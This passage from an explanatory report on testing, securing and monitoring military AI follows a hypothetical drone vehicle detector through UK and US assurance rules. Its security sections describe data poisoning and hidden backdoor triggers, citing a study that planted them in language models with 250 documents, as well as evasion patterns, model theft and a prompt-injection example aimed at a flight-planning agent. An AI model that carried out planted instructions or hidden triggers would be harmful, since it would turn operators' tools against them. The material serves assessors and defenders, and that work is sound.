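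The British rating has a weakness because it measures the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. For the invented detector, a team might assume that operators cancel nearly every false mark and so rate the risk as moderate. If tired operators cancelled only half of them, the project would have been approved at too low a level. An assessor should therefore look for a trial of the safeguard as well as of the detector.

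### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark has to specify the kind of error as well as the rate. A more sensitive detector usually misses fewer military vehicles but flags more civilian ones. CDAO asks teams which error would be worse, given the consequences and the people affected. The invented specification is stricter about false flags because they could draw military attention to civilians.

Even a strict limit can produce poor results if military vehicles are rare. Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones. A detector that only just met both limits would flag about 10 of the civilian vehicles and 9 of the military ones, so roughly half of its marks would be wrong. The team has to know what traffic to expect before it can tell whether 1 per cent is good enough.

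One way to choose a limit is to compare the system with whatever it replaces. JSP 936 allows a team to argue that the AI creates no more risk than the people or software that did the job before. This is a sensible standard, but it requires data on the old method, such as how often analysts mistake tractors for trucks.

### How many trials are enough

JSP 936 requires teams to show that they have met their targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Standard statistics can be used to calculate how many trials that level of confidence requires. In the hypothetical example, a trial is one flight past one civilian vehicle, and the detector fails if it flags the vehicle as military.

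Let p be the probability of failure in a single trial. The probability of success is then 1 − p, and the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided that the trials are independent. The team wants a run of successes so long that a detector with a failure rate of p or worse would rarely achieve it. With 95 per cent confidence, "rarely" means no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

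Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of trials, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 per cent, p is 0.01 and the formula gives 298.07, so the team needs 299 trials without a failure. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995, about ten times as many.

The result means that a detector at or above the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the detector meets the limit.

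Good systems can also often fail this test. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. The team could instead plan 473 trials and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence. But it has to choose the plan before testing starts. If it kept flying until it had 299 successes in a row, even a poor detector would pass eventually.

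The invented specification has five conditions: snow, dusk, rain, dust and clear daylight. Each needs its own 299 trials, 1,495 in all, because success in one condition is little evidence of success in another. Snow at dusk is arguably a sixth condition. If a team ran only 299 trials altogether, about 60 in each of the five conditions, and all succeeded, it could claim a failure rate below 1 per cent for that particular mixture. For snow alone, 60 successful trials support only a claim that the rate is below about 5 per cent.

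Testing five conditions also gives the detector more chances to pass by luck. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent in all five, it would have about a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one test. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the team would need 99 per cent confidence in each condition, which requires 459 trials per condition.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and representative. Video at 30 frames a second produces 299 frames within ten seconds, but 299 pictures of the same van are closer to one trial than to 299. Different vehicles filmed on one sunny afternoon are better, but they still share the same light and camera. The European Defence Agency defines data as representative when its main characteristics have a similar distribution to those the system will meet in use. This is difficult to achieve in war because the enemy influences what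 the system will meet. A random sample of ordinary vehicles gives no confidence about disguised ones, so a programme also needs adversarial tests.

Large numbers of trials also cost money. At 0.1 per cent, the five conditions would take 14,975 trials, far more than most programmes could fly. Computer-generated images are cheaper, but JSP 936 warns that AI can detect features that people don't notice. If all the artificial snow has the same subtle texture, thousands of successful trials may show only that the detector copes with that texture.

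### Testing and recording the case

The European Defence Agency divides testing into six phases, from defining requirements to final validation before deployment. Simulation and field trials come in the middle, followed by a phase in which engineers refine the model. The order matters because approval should depend on tests of the refined version, not on field results from an earlier one.

Testers also need to run the model on the hardware that will carry it in use. Developers normally train a model on powerful computers and then shrink it to fit that hardware. The agency warns that shrinking can make the installed version behave differently from the trained model, and wants verification on both platforms. In the hypothetical case, 299 good results from a data centre would not show how the compressed detector performs on the drone's small processor. CDAO likewise wants an operational test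 on the operational hardware.

JSP 936 requires teams to test up to the edges of the operating context and to show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside it. For the invented detector, testers would fly at 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100 metres, and check what happens at nightfall. A safe response might be to stop sending coordinates and show a warning while the video continues.

After testing, the team has to assemble the evidence into a case that someone else can check. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US Defense Department, organises this case around explicit "assurance claims", each with its evidence. One claim for the hypothetical detector would be that it flags fewer than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles in snow. The evidence would include the 299 trials, the origin of the training video and the security test reports. An assessor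 could then trace the claim back to the flight logs and see if a condition had no evidence, a gap that a large file of good results could otherwise hide.

The same record can serve several reviewers. According to CDAO's slides *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, one purpose of the toolkit is to help programmes show, in the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, that they are consistent with the ethical principles.

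### Unrepresentative data and widening use

A programme can follow all these steps and still get a misleading result, often because the test data share a flaw with the training data. Suppose all the detector's video came from one military exercise, in which army trucks drove in convoys and civilian vehicles drove alone. The detector might learn to recognise convoys. If the team set aside part of the same video for verification, the detector would pass easily but later flag a line of civilian lorries at a border crossing.

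JSP 936 recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, which would probably expose this flaw. Many programmes will struggle to do this. The European Defence Agency notes that military data are often scarce or secret, and that a mission in a new environment can make existing data obsolete. Neither problem has a quick solution, so it is often more honest to approve a narrower use until better data arrive.

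Approved uses also tend to widen. The invented detector is approved to help plan surveillance flights, where a false flag wastes a little fuel. Suppose a year later a unit connects the planning tool to another program that proposes artillery targets. The detector's software hasn't changed and its test results are still accurate, but a false flag could now kill someone. The 1 per cent limit that was reasonable for planning flights would be much too loose. A 0.1 per cent limit would require about ten times the original 299 trials in each condition.

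Both the American and British procedures anticipate this. CDAO asks teams to consider the risks of using a system for anything other than its original purpose, and asks whether they have a way to update their reviews when the field of application changes. JSP 936 requires a new ethical risk assessment when a material change in scope or outputs suggests a different level of risk. But somebody has to notice the change, and the people who connect two programs may never have seen the detector's specification, while the engineers who wrote it may not hear about the connection.

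Performance can also change when the system and its purpose stay the same. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into service as its surroundings or its enemies change. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance after fielding, but CSIS finds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for this. Without such terms, a supplier may have little reason to pay for more trials.

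### General-purpose models

This approach is hard to apply to large language models. The hypothetical detector takes in video and outputs marks, so a team can list the conditions and sample from each. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any written request, so there is no obvious population from which to draw a representative sample of 299. Reasonable people may also disagree about whether a given answer is a failure.

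Language models' errors can also be harder to see. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that their wrong answers can be credible enough to mislead people into poor decisions. An operator can spot a false mark on a tractor by looking at the picture, but may have to read the original reports to notice an invented detail in a fluent intelligence summary.

The practical approach is to approve a specific application instead of the model behind it. "Summarise vehicle maintenance records for supply officers" is a defined use. Testers can sample real records, decide what counts as a serious omission and count the failures. The results would not apply to summaries of intelligence reports, even with the same model. This approach gives up much of the appeal of a general model, which is that one product can do many jobs without separate approvals.

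It also requires some control over what people type. A vehicle detector can't draft an order, but a supply officer with access to a language model can easily ask it to. The JSP 936 directive applies to language models in personnel applications but excludes common office tools "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". This boundary is awkward because the same office assistant could fall outside the directive when an officer uses it to write an invitation and arguably inside it when that officer asks for a plan of attack.

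The January 2026 American policy of allowing "any lawful use" makes the problem worse for testers because it sets a legal boundary without specifying a task, users or conditions. A programme would still have to define a use before it could test anything. Technical standards offer limited help so far. The European Defence Agency found that most standards work on trustworthy AI still concerned supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the invented detector does. It recommends that Europe develop a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI for defence.

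### When a change requires a new test

A team should write its retest triggers into the original approval, because people under pressure will find reasons to call a change minor. JSP 936 supplies most of a list. Applied to the invented detector, it would look like this:

- New training data: test the old abilities as well as the new ones.
- A new processor or operating system: show that performance is still satisfactory.
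- A different drone or camera: analyse the differences and deal with any that matter.
- A new purpose or type of user: reassess the ethical risk and check that human control still works.

These triggers work only if there is time to act on them, and the European Defence Agency describes a case in which there may not be. Overnight, an enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation, and the detection software on a fighter aircraft can no longer find them. Engineers could retrain the model before the next day's mission, but repeating the whole approval process might take too long. The agency concludes that engineers and certifying authorities need to invent new approaches, but it does not claim to have one.

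If the programme has kept recordings of its earlier trials, a computer could run the retrained model on all 1,495 of them overnight to check whether it has lost an old skill. The evidence for the new skill will be much weaker, because the team may have only a few pictures of the new camouflage. The recordings also become less useful as a test with repeated use. If engineers reject every version that fails on them, they will end up with a model that suits those recordings, and the results will no longer be independent.

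Continuous updating creates a similar problem at a slower pace. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that if developers plan and write new versions while testers are still examining old ones, flaws accumulate and become more expensive to fix. A team that updates every week and needs a month to test will always be using a version it hasn't finished testing. The European Defence Agency expects programmes to rely more on checks that run while a system is in use. These checks can limit the damage from a bad update, but they find the fault only after the system has gone into service.

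### The counter-drone memo and the argument over speed

A recent American order, by contrast, is based on the assumption that there is too much retesting. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed a memo to speed up the approval of equipment for detecting and stopping hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk". If another part of the government has already approved a component, use or test result, officials must use the existing documents to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. They must also issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

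The memo treats delay itself as a danger. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a revised version, dated 5 November, that requires officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The reported revisions mainly concern how legal reviews reach the department's lawyers.

There is a good case for much of this. A second review of an identical system in an identical use produces little new evidence, and a successful drone trial is equally informative whether the army or the air force flew the drone. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and a base without a working defence is exposed while it waits for approval. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* also lists uncertainty about testing among the reasons the department has been slow to adopt AI.

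Interim approvals could even lead to more honest testing if they permitted only what the evidence so far supported. For example, after 60 successful trials in snow, a commander might use the hypothetical detector in snow with a second analyst checking every mark, while the other 239 trials continued.

One objection to the memo is that officials need a "new risk" to justify a review, but often need the review to find out whether a change has created one. This hardly matters for a steel bracket, but it matters a great deal for a retrained model, which can have the same name, screen and purpose as the old one and still have lost its ability to recognise something in the rain. JSP 936 handles this better because any update to the AI itself triggers testing, without anyone first having to prove that the risk has changed.

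Officials may also find it easier to approve a doubtful request than to refuse it, because anyone who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to a special task force. The memo's definition of success works against this incentive, since equipment doesn't count as a success until operators can use it lawfully and safely, but that standard is harder to enforce than a deadline.

Jane Pinelis, then the Pentagon's chief of AI assurance, argued in 2022 that the United States would never field a system before ensuring that it was safe, secure and effective just to move quickly. "We don't need to be the fastest," she said, according to FedScoop, adding that it was enough to be fast enough, and better. Her standard is hard to apply without knowing how fast the enemy is moving, and the camouflage example suggests that "fast enough" may sometimes mean overnight.

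The disagreement would be much smaller if the department counted each newly trained version of a model as a different system. The ban on repeat reviews would then remove duplicate work on unchanged equipment, while a retrained model would still get its own review. These reviews would slow frequent updates, especially for the programmes that already find it hardest to test in time.

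## Securing data, models and software across the lifecycle

A review of a retrained model mostly looks for mistakes and can easily miss sabotage, because a competent attacker wants the altered model to pass its tests. If someone had tampered with its training, the invented vehicle detector could succeed in all 1,495 of its planned trials and still ignore one type of enemy truck. Besides test scores, an assessor therefore needs evidence about how the team built the model and who had access to it.

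The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) lists threats and controls for each stage of a system's life, from acquisition to disposal. The department took the threats from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE. ATLAS draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by security teams.

### How the Pentagon approves an AI system

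The guide separates the model from the "infrastructure layer", meaning the computers, storage and networks that host it. A senior official must authorise the infrastructure before anyone can use it. The model doesn't need its own authorisation, but the team assesses it and adds the assessment to the infrastructure's file. The assessment includes where the model came from, how developers trained it, and the results of scans and security tests. For the invented drone, the team would add the detector's assessment to the onboard computer's file.

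Authorisation is compulsory, but teams can choose the controls they consider appropriate and feasible, provided they record any departures in the security plan. The guide isn't retroactive, although the Department of Defense wants organisations to apply it at annual reviews and, where feasible, when they update older systems.

An authorised system may also have serious known flaws. If a scan finds a high or critical flaw that the team can't fix before fielding, the official can refuse approval or grant it with a written justification and a plan to address the flaw. An assessor should ask for this plan, because the approval alone doesn't show which risks the official accepted.

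The department concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much security evidence is enough. David McKeown, then its chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that an early set of AI controls was "a little bit more vague" than usual, "but it's a start". The 2025 guide lists more than a hundred controls for protecting models during development but sets no pass mark for them.

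For the invented detector, the main attacks and the evidence about them might look like this:

| Stage | Possible attack | Main control | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | An enemy adds doctored pictures to a public collection that the team downloads | Record the source of every batch and detect later changes | The history of a few images picked at random |
| Training | An insider relabels trucks with a certain mark as civilian | Limit access and have two people approve changes | Access logs and approvals for one real change |
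| Suppliers | A ready-made model contains malicious code or a hidden trigger | Vet suppliers, then scan and test their models | List of components, scan results, training history |
| Fielding | The enemy paints patterns on its trucks | Test flights against hostile testers | Miss rate for the most successful pattern |
| Updates | The enemy stages scenes for the drone to film, hoping to influence the next version | Stop learning in the field and check new video before using it | Written conditions for retraining, test results for each version |
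| Retirement or capture | The enemy copies the model from a crashed drone | Encrypt the model and keep track of copies | Inventory of copies, disposal records |

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can add new examples to the training data, change existing images or labels, or alter the learning process itself. The Department of Defense groups these attacks under "model poisoning", but they require different degrees of access. Almost anyone might be able to add a doctored picture to a public collection, but an attacker who wants to change the labels on a team's own video has to get into its storage.

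A crude attack that made the hypothetical detector worse at everything would probably show up in verification, but a narrow attack is harder to find. If the attacker relabelled only trucks with a white stripe on the bonnet, and such trucks were rare, the detector's overall score would hardly change.

The guide focuses mostly on controlling and recording access. It recommends encrypting training data in storage and in transit, limiting access to authorised people and devices, and monitoring training to confirm that the model learns from the correct data. It also advises teams to document where the data came from and how reliable the source is.

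Such records narrow down who could have introduced poisoned data, though they don't detect the poisoning itself. They also show which models a team should stop trusting if a source later turns out to be bad. The records are of little use unless the team can trace training images to a flight, a camera and the person who labelled them. An assessor can check this with little effort by asking the team to trace a few images picked at random.

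### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. On that assumption, large models seem hard to poison, because even a small share of a huge dataset is a lot of material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

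Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Larger models generally received more text, as is normal practice. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to train a model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

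The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

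Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned model performed about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data. This experiment is probably more relevant to defence programmes, which are more likely to adapt an existing model than to train a large one from scratch.

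The researchers planted only simple behaviours and did not check whether those planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages of a commercial model's training. They tested only language models, so the results don't show that 250 doctored images would compromise a vehicle detector, or that anyone has poisoned a military system in service. A ministry's own surveillance video is also harder for an outsider to alter than a web page.

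Even so, the study is a good reason not to accept "99.99 per cent of our data is clean" as evidence of security. Suppose the hypothetical detector learned from a million images and 250 doctored ones were enough to compromise it. Inspectors who checked 1,000 images at random would have only about a 22 per cent chance of finding any of the 250. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to check about 12,000 images, or about 240,000 if the team expanded the dataset to 20 million and the attacker still needed only 250. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise every doctored image they checked.

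### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors. Even 299 successful tests in snow would provide no evidence of how the system would respond to a trigger that none of the test vehicles carried.

Evidence about the training process has to fill part of this gap. The Department of Defense recommends ordinary protections against insider threats: dividing sensitive duties, requiring two people to authorise certain changes, screening staff and keeping audit logs. An assessor can check whether they work by choosing one real change to the training data, asking who made and approved it, and comparing the answers with the logs.

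A team could also train a second model on data from a different source and run both on the same video. Where their outputs differ, someone should look at the images. This would be expensive and wouldn't reveal a trigger that never appeared in the video, but it could expose systematic errors from one bad source.

More training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. Earlier work is also inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models,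 but those backdoors were not inserted during the first stage of training. A programme that retrains a suspect model on clean data therefore reduces the risk by an unknown amount.

### Suppliers and open components

Even a careful team can introduce security flaws through the components it buys or downloads. A developer of the hypothetical detector would probably start with a public model that already recognised everyday objects, then fine-tune it on military vehicles. The Department of Defense warns of poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and commercial products, and vulnerable cloud services. It wants contracts to require suppliers to meet the same security standards as the organisation that will use the system.

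One of the main documents is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. If researchers discover a flaw in a component, the list shows which systems use that component. The list is less useful for models because it can identify the public model inside the detector but not what that model learned.

Some attacks hide malicious code in the file that stores a model, so that the code runs when a computer loads the file. A scanner has a reasonable chance of finding such code, but it is much less likely to find a trigger that exists only as a pattern in the model's weights. An assessor should therefore treat a clean scan as evidence only about malicious code in the file, and ask separately for the model's training history.

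Supply-chain guidance described by TechInformed recommends similar measures, including integrity checks, malware scans, limited permissions and continued patching. It describes outside services as the most complex risk because they can bring in weaknesses from their own suppliers. According to the guidance, most hardware risks are the same as in other computer systems, but specialised AI chips come with drivers and built-in software that attackers can target. Checking only the hypothetical drone's detector would therefore leave the processor's own software unchecked.

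### Software written with AI

AI may write some of the software around a model. On 31 August 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed an instruction, "Accelerated Mission Software", that sets conditions for using AI in software development. It took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials consider AI a "force multiplier" for the speed and quality of software development and want the department to use it.

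Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and give it the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Developers remain fully accountable for the result.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to speed up the invented detector, and the assistant shortens the code that stops the marks above 2,000 metres. The new code might run faster but fail at exactly 2,000 metres. Because this is a safety function, a named person would have to read and approve the change. This rule works only if somebody recognises that the function is critical, so a programme should list its critical functions in advance. Reviewers also need enough time. If an assistant produces ten times as much code for the same number of reviewers, approval could easily become a formality.

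Teams must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and include it in the evidence for that software. If investigators later found that one version of an assistant often made a particular mistake, they could use the record to decide where to look for it. The record covers the AI tools that helped write or test the software, so it doesn't replace the history of the detector's own training images.

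The instruction also bars developers from entering non-public code or documentation into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's systems and is approved for use there. MeriTalk reports that for proprietary software, they may use only services developed using the Tailoring Guide's requirements and authorised through the department's cybersecurity process. The guide is thus more binding for a coding assistant than for many of the systems it was meant to protect. Suppliers must agree by contract not to share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models, and must let officials audit the service.

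For AI capabilities in general, the departmental instruction requires each part of the department to determine the risks of each use, verify performance before fielding and monitor it afterwards. The ethical principles set a similar lifecycle requirement.

The department also has a policy, headed "Default to Enterprise Reuse", that teams should use existing software before writing their own. Shared code gets more scrutiny and one repair can fix many systems, but one missed flaw can also affect all of them.

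### Evasion attacks in the field

Once the hypothetical detector is in use, an enemy no longer needs access to its data or software to attack it. A painted pattern may hide a military truck from the detector, or make it mistake civilian trucks for military ones and fill the analyst's screen with false detections.

A Department of Defense guide lists evasion as one of 23 threats to systems in use. It has a single paragraph of general measures against all of them, including access control, encryption, scanning and monitoring. These measures protect the computer, but they can't stop someone from painting a truck to fool the system. The guide also lists checks on a system's inputs, which could reject a corrupted video file but not a clear picture of a painted truck, because that is valid input.

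Evasion therefore needs its own tests. The guide's discussion of suppliers calls for testing in realistic contested conditions, and the directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against enemies who adapt. For the invented detector, testers could fly past the same truck with and without a pattern, at the same height and in the same light. If the detector missed the truck on 8 of 100 passes without the pattern and 60 of 100 with it, the pattern would be the likely cause. Real flights matter because a pattern that works against a detector in a still image may not work from a moving drone.

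Average results can be badly misleading. Suppose the testers try 20 patterns, of which 19 have no effect and one hides the truck every time. If the detector never misses a plain truck, the average miss rate is 5 per cent, below the hypothetical limit of 10 per cent. But an enemy that discovered the successful pattern would paint it on every truck, raising the miss rate to 100 per cent. An assessor should ask for the worst result and the number of patterns tested.

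The testers' knowledge also matters, because outsiders who guess at patterns will usually do worse than people who can try thousands on a copy of the model. A report only that the red team failed is weak evidence if the team had two days and no copy.

Monitoring a system in service can help, but attackers may target the monitoring too. The department warns that attackers can flood a system with misleading data, or send it queries that make monitoring more expensive. They might also attack the means of stopping the system.

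### Hostile instructions for language models

Unlike a vehicle detector, a language model can follow written instructions, including ones planted by an enemy. The risk is greatest with agents, which are language models that can use other software to carry out tasks. Suppose the tool that plans the hypothetical drone's flights used an agent to read field reports. An enemy could leave a document for soldiers to find, containing an instruction for any AI that reads it to keep drones away from a certain valley.

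Prompt injection is an attack that hides an instruction in material a language model processes. It works because the model receives both its instructions and this material as text, and may confuse them. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user gets a model to break its own rules, prompt injection can happen to an honest user who never notices the hidden instruction.

The Department of Defense lists "injection attacks" in its guide but doesn't explain whether the term includes instructions hidden in ordinary documents. Several of its general controls are still useful, especially "least privilege", which means giving a system only the permissions it needs. If the agent could propose flights but not order them, the hidden sentence might produce a bad proposal for a human planner to reject. If it could also send messages and delete files, the same sentence might do far more damage.

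An assessor should ask for a list of everything an AI agent can do without approval. Testers should also plant instructions in each type of document the agent reads and record what it does afterwards. An agent may write a sensible summary of a report and still carry out an order hidden in it.

### Stealing the model

An enemy can steal a model by copying its file, or by sending it many inputs and training a substitute on the outputs. The second method would be difficult against the hypothetical detector, because outsiders can't see the marks it makes on the analyst's screen. A language model with thousands of users is more exposed to this method.

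An enemy that steals a model gains the benefit of expensive work and can evade the model more easily. With a copy of the detector, it could test patterns in private until one worked, then paint that pattern on its trucks. The Department of Defense's guide lists training a "proxy model" and verifying an attack among the threats. Some attacks can also reveal information about a model's training data, which matters for privacy.

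The guide recommends encrypting stored models in the field and having the intelligence agencies assess whether a system gives American forces a technical advantage. If it does, the programme should follow the department's rules on protecting critical technology, including those against tampering. An assessor should ask where a drone keeps the key to its encrypted model. If the key is on the same memory chip as the model, whoever captures the drone may get both.

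### Updates and retraining

An update can repair a flaw or introduce a new one. An attacker who can send false updates does not need to break into each drone, so every drone should check that an update comes from an authorised source before installing it. The White House's June 2026 rule against suppliers changing military AI without government approval is partly aimed at the same danger.

Retraining gives an enemy another way to attack a model. If the hypothetical team used its own surveillance video to train the next version, an enemy that knew this could drive military trucks among civilian ones for several weeks, hoping that rushed annotators would label the whole group as civilian. The Department of Defense lists continued training after fielding as a threat and notes that when a model stops learning affects how others can attack it. It wants teams to define, before fielding, the conditions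 for retraining. It would be safer to keep new video out of the detector's training data until someone had checked it.

Under the guide, adding a new model to an approved system doesn't usually require a new authorisation. The team must assess the model, and the responsible official decides whether the risk has changed enough to require one. This saves time, but when a model is retrained, the decision depends on someone noticing that the risk has changed, which is the same weakness as in the counter-drone memo. An assessor should look for the reasons behind a decision not to reauthorise, and for test results from the exact version in use.

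Fixing security flaws in the surrounding software can affect the model's performance, so the department expects the team to test the model again after administrators make repairs. For example, a patch that slowed the drone's processor could make the hypothetical detector miss fast-moving vehicles, leaving the system less safe even though it was more secure.

The recommended controls include removing old versions of software, so that attackers can't exploit their known flaws, and keeping earlier configurations, so that a team can return to them if an update fails. These two controls seem to conflict, but a team can do both by deleting the old version from the drone and keeping a protected copy elsewhere.

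### Retirement and capture

Under the guide, disposal has to cover the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), its data, its test results and the software packages around it. Test results are easy to overlook, but for the invented detector they would include the conditions in which it performed worst, which would be very useful to an enemy.

The Department of Defense accepts destroying the encryption keys as a way to destroy data in the cloud, since nobody can read the data without the keys. Disposal of storage devices must follow a separate National Security Agency manual. An assessor would compare the disposal records with an inventory of copies, including those on developers' laptops and in backups, because a certificate for one destroyed drive doesn't show whether other copies remain.

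A drone that crashes behind enemy lines leaves service without planned disposal, and the enemy may have months to examine it. Encryption helps only if the keys don't survive the crash in readable form. After a loss, the cautious assumption is that the enemy has a working copy of the drone's detector. The team should then repeat its evasion tests with testers who have full access to the model, because other drones in the fleet will still be running the same version.

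### What Congress has required

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on American defence policy, has begun to make some of this a legal duty. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover the whole lifecycle and include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The law also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August on current practice, security gaps and the risks of AI software in the department, including unauthorised software and models from foreign countries of concern. Section 1512 doesn't require the department to publish either document, so outside assessors may never see them.

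The law lists several threats that the policy must address, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering, model theft and malicious code in model files. It doesn't list data poisoning or evasion, though the list isn't exhaustive and the department could add them. But the standards in the law aim to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", and painting a truck to fool a detector doesn't manipulate the system. A department that followed the wording closely could write a thorough policy on language models and do little about the most obvious attack on a vehicle detector.

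U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host military AI. It requires the Defense Department to create a security framework and change its purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework covers source code, model weights, training data and the software that tests whether a system is trustworthy. Including the testing software is useful because an attacker who controls the test can make a bad model look good. Section 1513 also names data poisoning as a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* puts poisoning under Section 1512, but it appears only in the text of Section 1513.

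Section 1513 requires protection proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should be similar to those for national security systems. The department must also weigh the benefits of security against the risk of slowing AI development, which gives contractors an argument for lighter rules. Congress required a progress update after 180 days but set no deadline for the framework.

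The next annual defence act is unfinished, but the House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. This could help establish how often such attacks succeed against military systems, which public catalogues can't show well because they can include only what victims or researchers disclose.

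The same bill also shows the pressure to move faster. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a plan in the committee's version to speed up the security authorisation and deployment of AI models. The subcommittee proposal published by the House Armed Services Committee numbers this plan Section 1512, the same number as the 2025 provision, but the two are separate. The committee's version would also add at least three weapons platforms to a trial of near-real-time cyber monitoring.

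When the House voted, the Senate had not begun debating its own bill, because an attempt to start had failed on 14 July. In mid-November the act still faced an "uncertain and politically complicated future", according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

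## Detecting unintended consequences in operation

A model can pass its tests, be deployed without tampering and still cause harm. Under the governability principle, it should be possible to detect that harm. A monitor, which may be a person, software or both, can look for inputs outside the defined use, unintended behaviour, and unintended consequences in the world. Any of these can occur without the others. The hypothetical vehicle detector might work perfectly over a town, where nobody has approved its use, and fail over open country in good light.

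### Monitoring inputs and behaviour

The simplest input checks enforce the hypothetical drone's limits on height, night flights and towns using only its altimeter, clock and position, without examining the picture. Such rules rarely go wrong, but they cover only the conditions that someone thought to list.

For everything else, engineers can use a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs. The detector turns each image into numbers that describe its features. Engineers store the numbers for the training images, and software measures how far each new image's numbers are from them. An image of a flooded valley might be far enough from all the training images to raise an alarm. Every new image differs a little from the old ones, so someone has to decide how much difference should raise an alarm.

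A system can also warn its user when its confidence is low. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, includes a mock-up of such a warning for a submarine crew. The software can't classify a fishing boat as civilian or military, and a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the result traces the problem to the boat's harpoon. The mock-up is a designer's illustration, not a trial with real crews. Models can also produce wrong results with high confidence for objects they have never seen, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a result is correct.

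Detecting unintended behaviour usually means comparing the system's outputs with confirmed outcomes. Suppose analysts check 200 civilian vehicles a week and find that a detector has flagged 2 of them as military, a rate of 1 per cent. The team decides to investigate any week with 6 or more such errors. If the true rate stays at 1 per cent, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1.6 per cent of weeks, or slightly less than once a year. If the true rate triples to 3 per cent, the team has about a 56 per cent chance of noticing in the first week. It could improve that chance by checking more vehicles or accepting more false alarms.

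Analysts who check only marked vehicles will find false marks but not missed trucks, so they also need to check a random sample of unmarked images. Even then, it may be impossible to confirm what a vehicle behind enemy lines was.

Behavioural limits can be checked without waiting for confirmed outcomes. The software could raise an alarm if the detector marks 40 vehicles in a minute when it normally marks 4, or if its classification of the same parked lorry keeps changing. Comparing the detector with a second model, already suggested as a defence against poisoned data, can also help. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB summarise a related proposal by the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo to monitor defence AI in the field with baseline models. None of these checks would catch a plausible error that both models make.

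### Finding effects in the world

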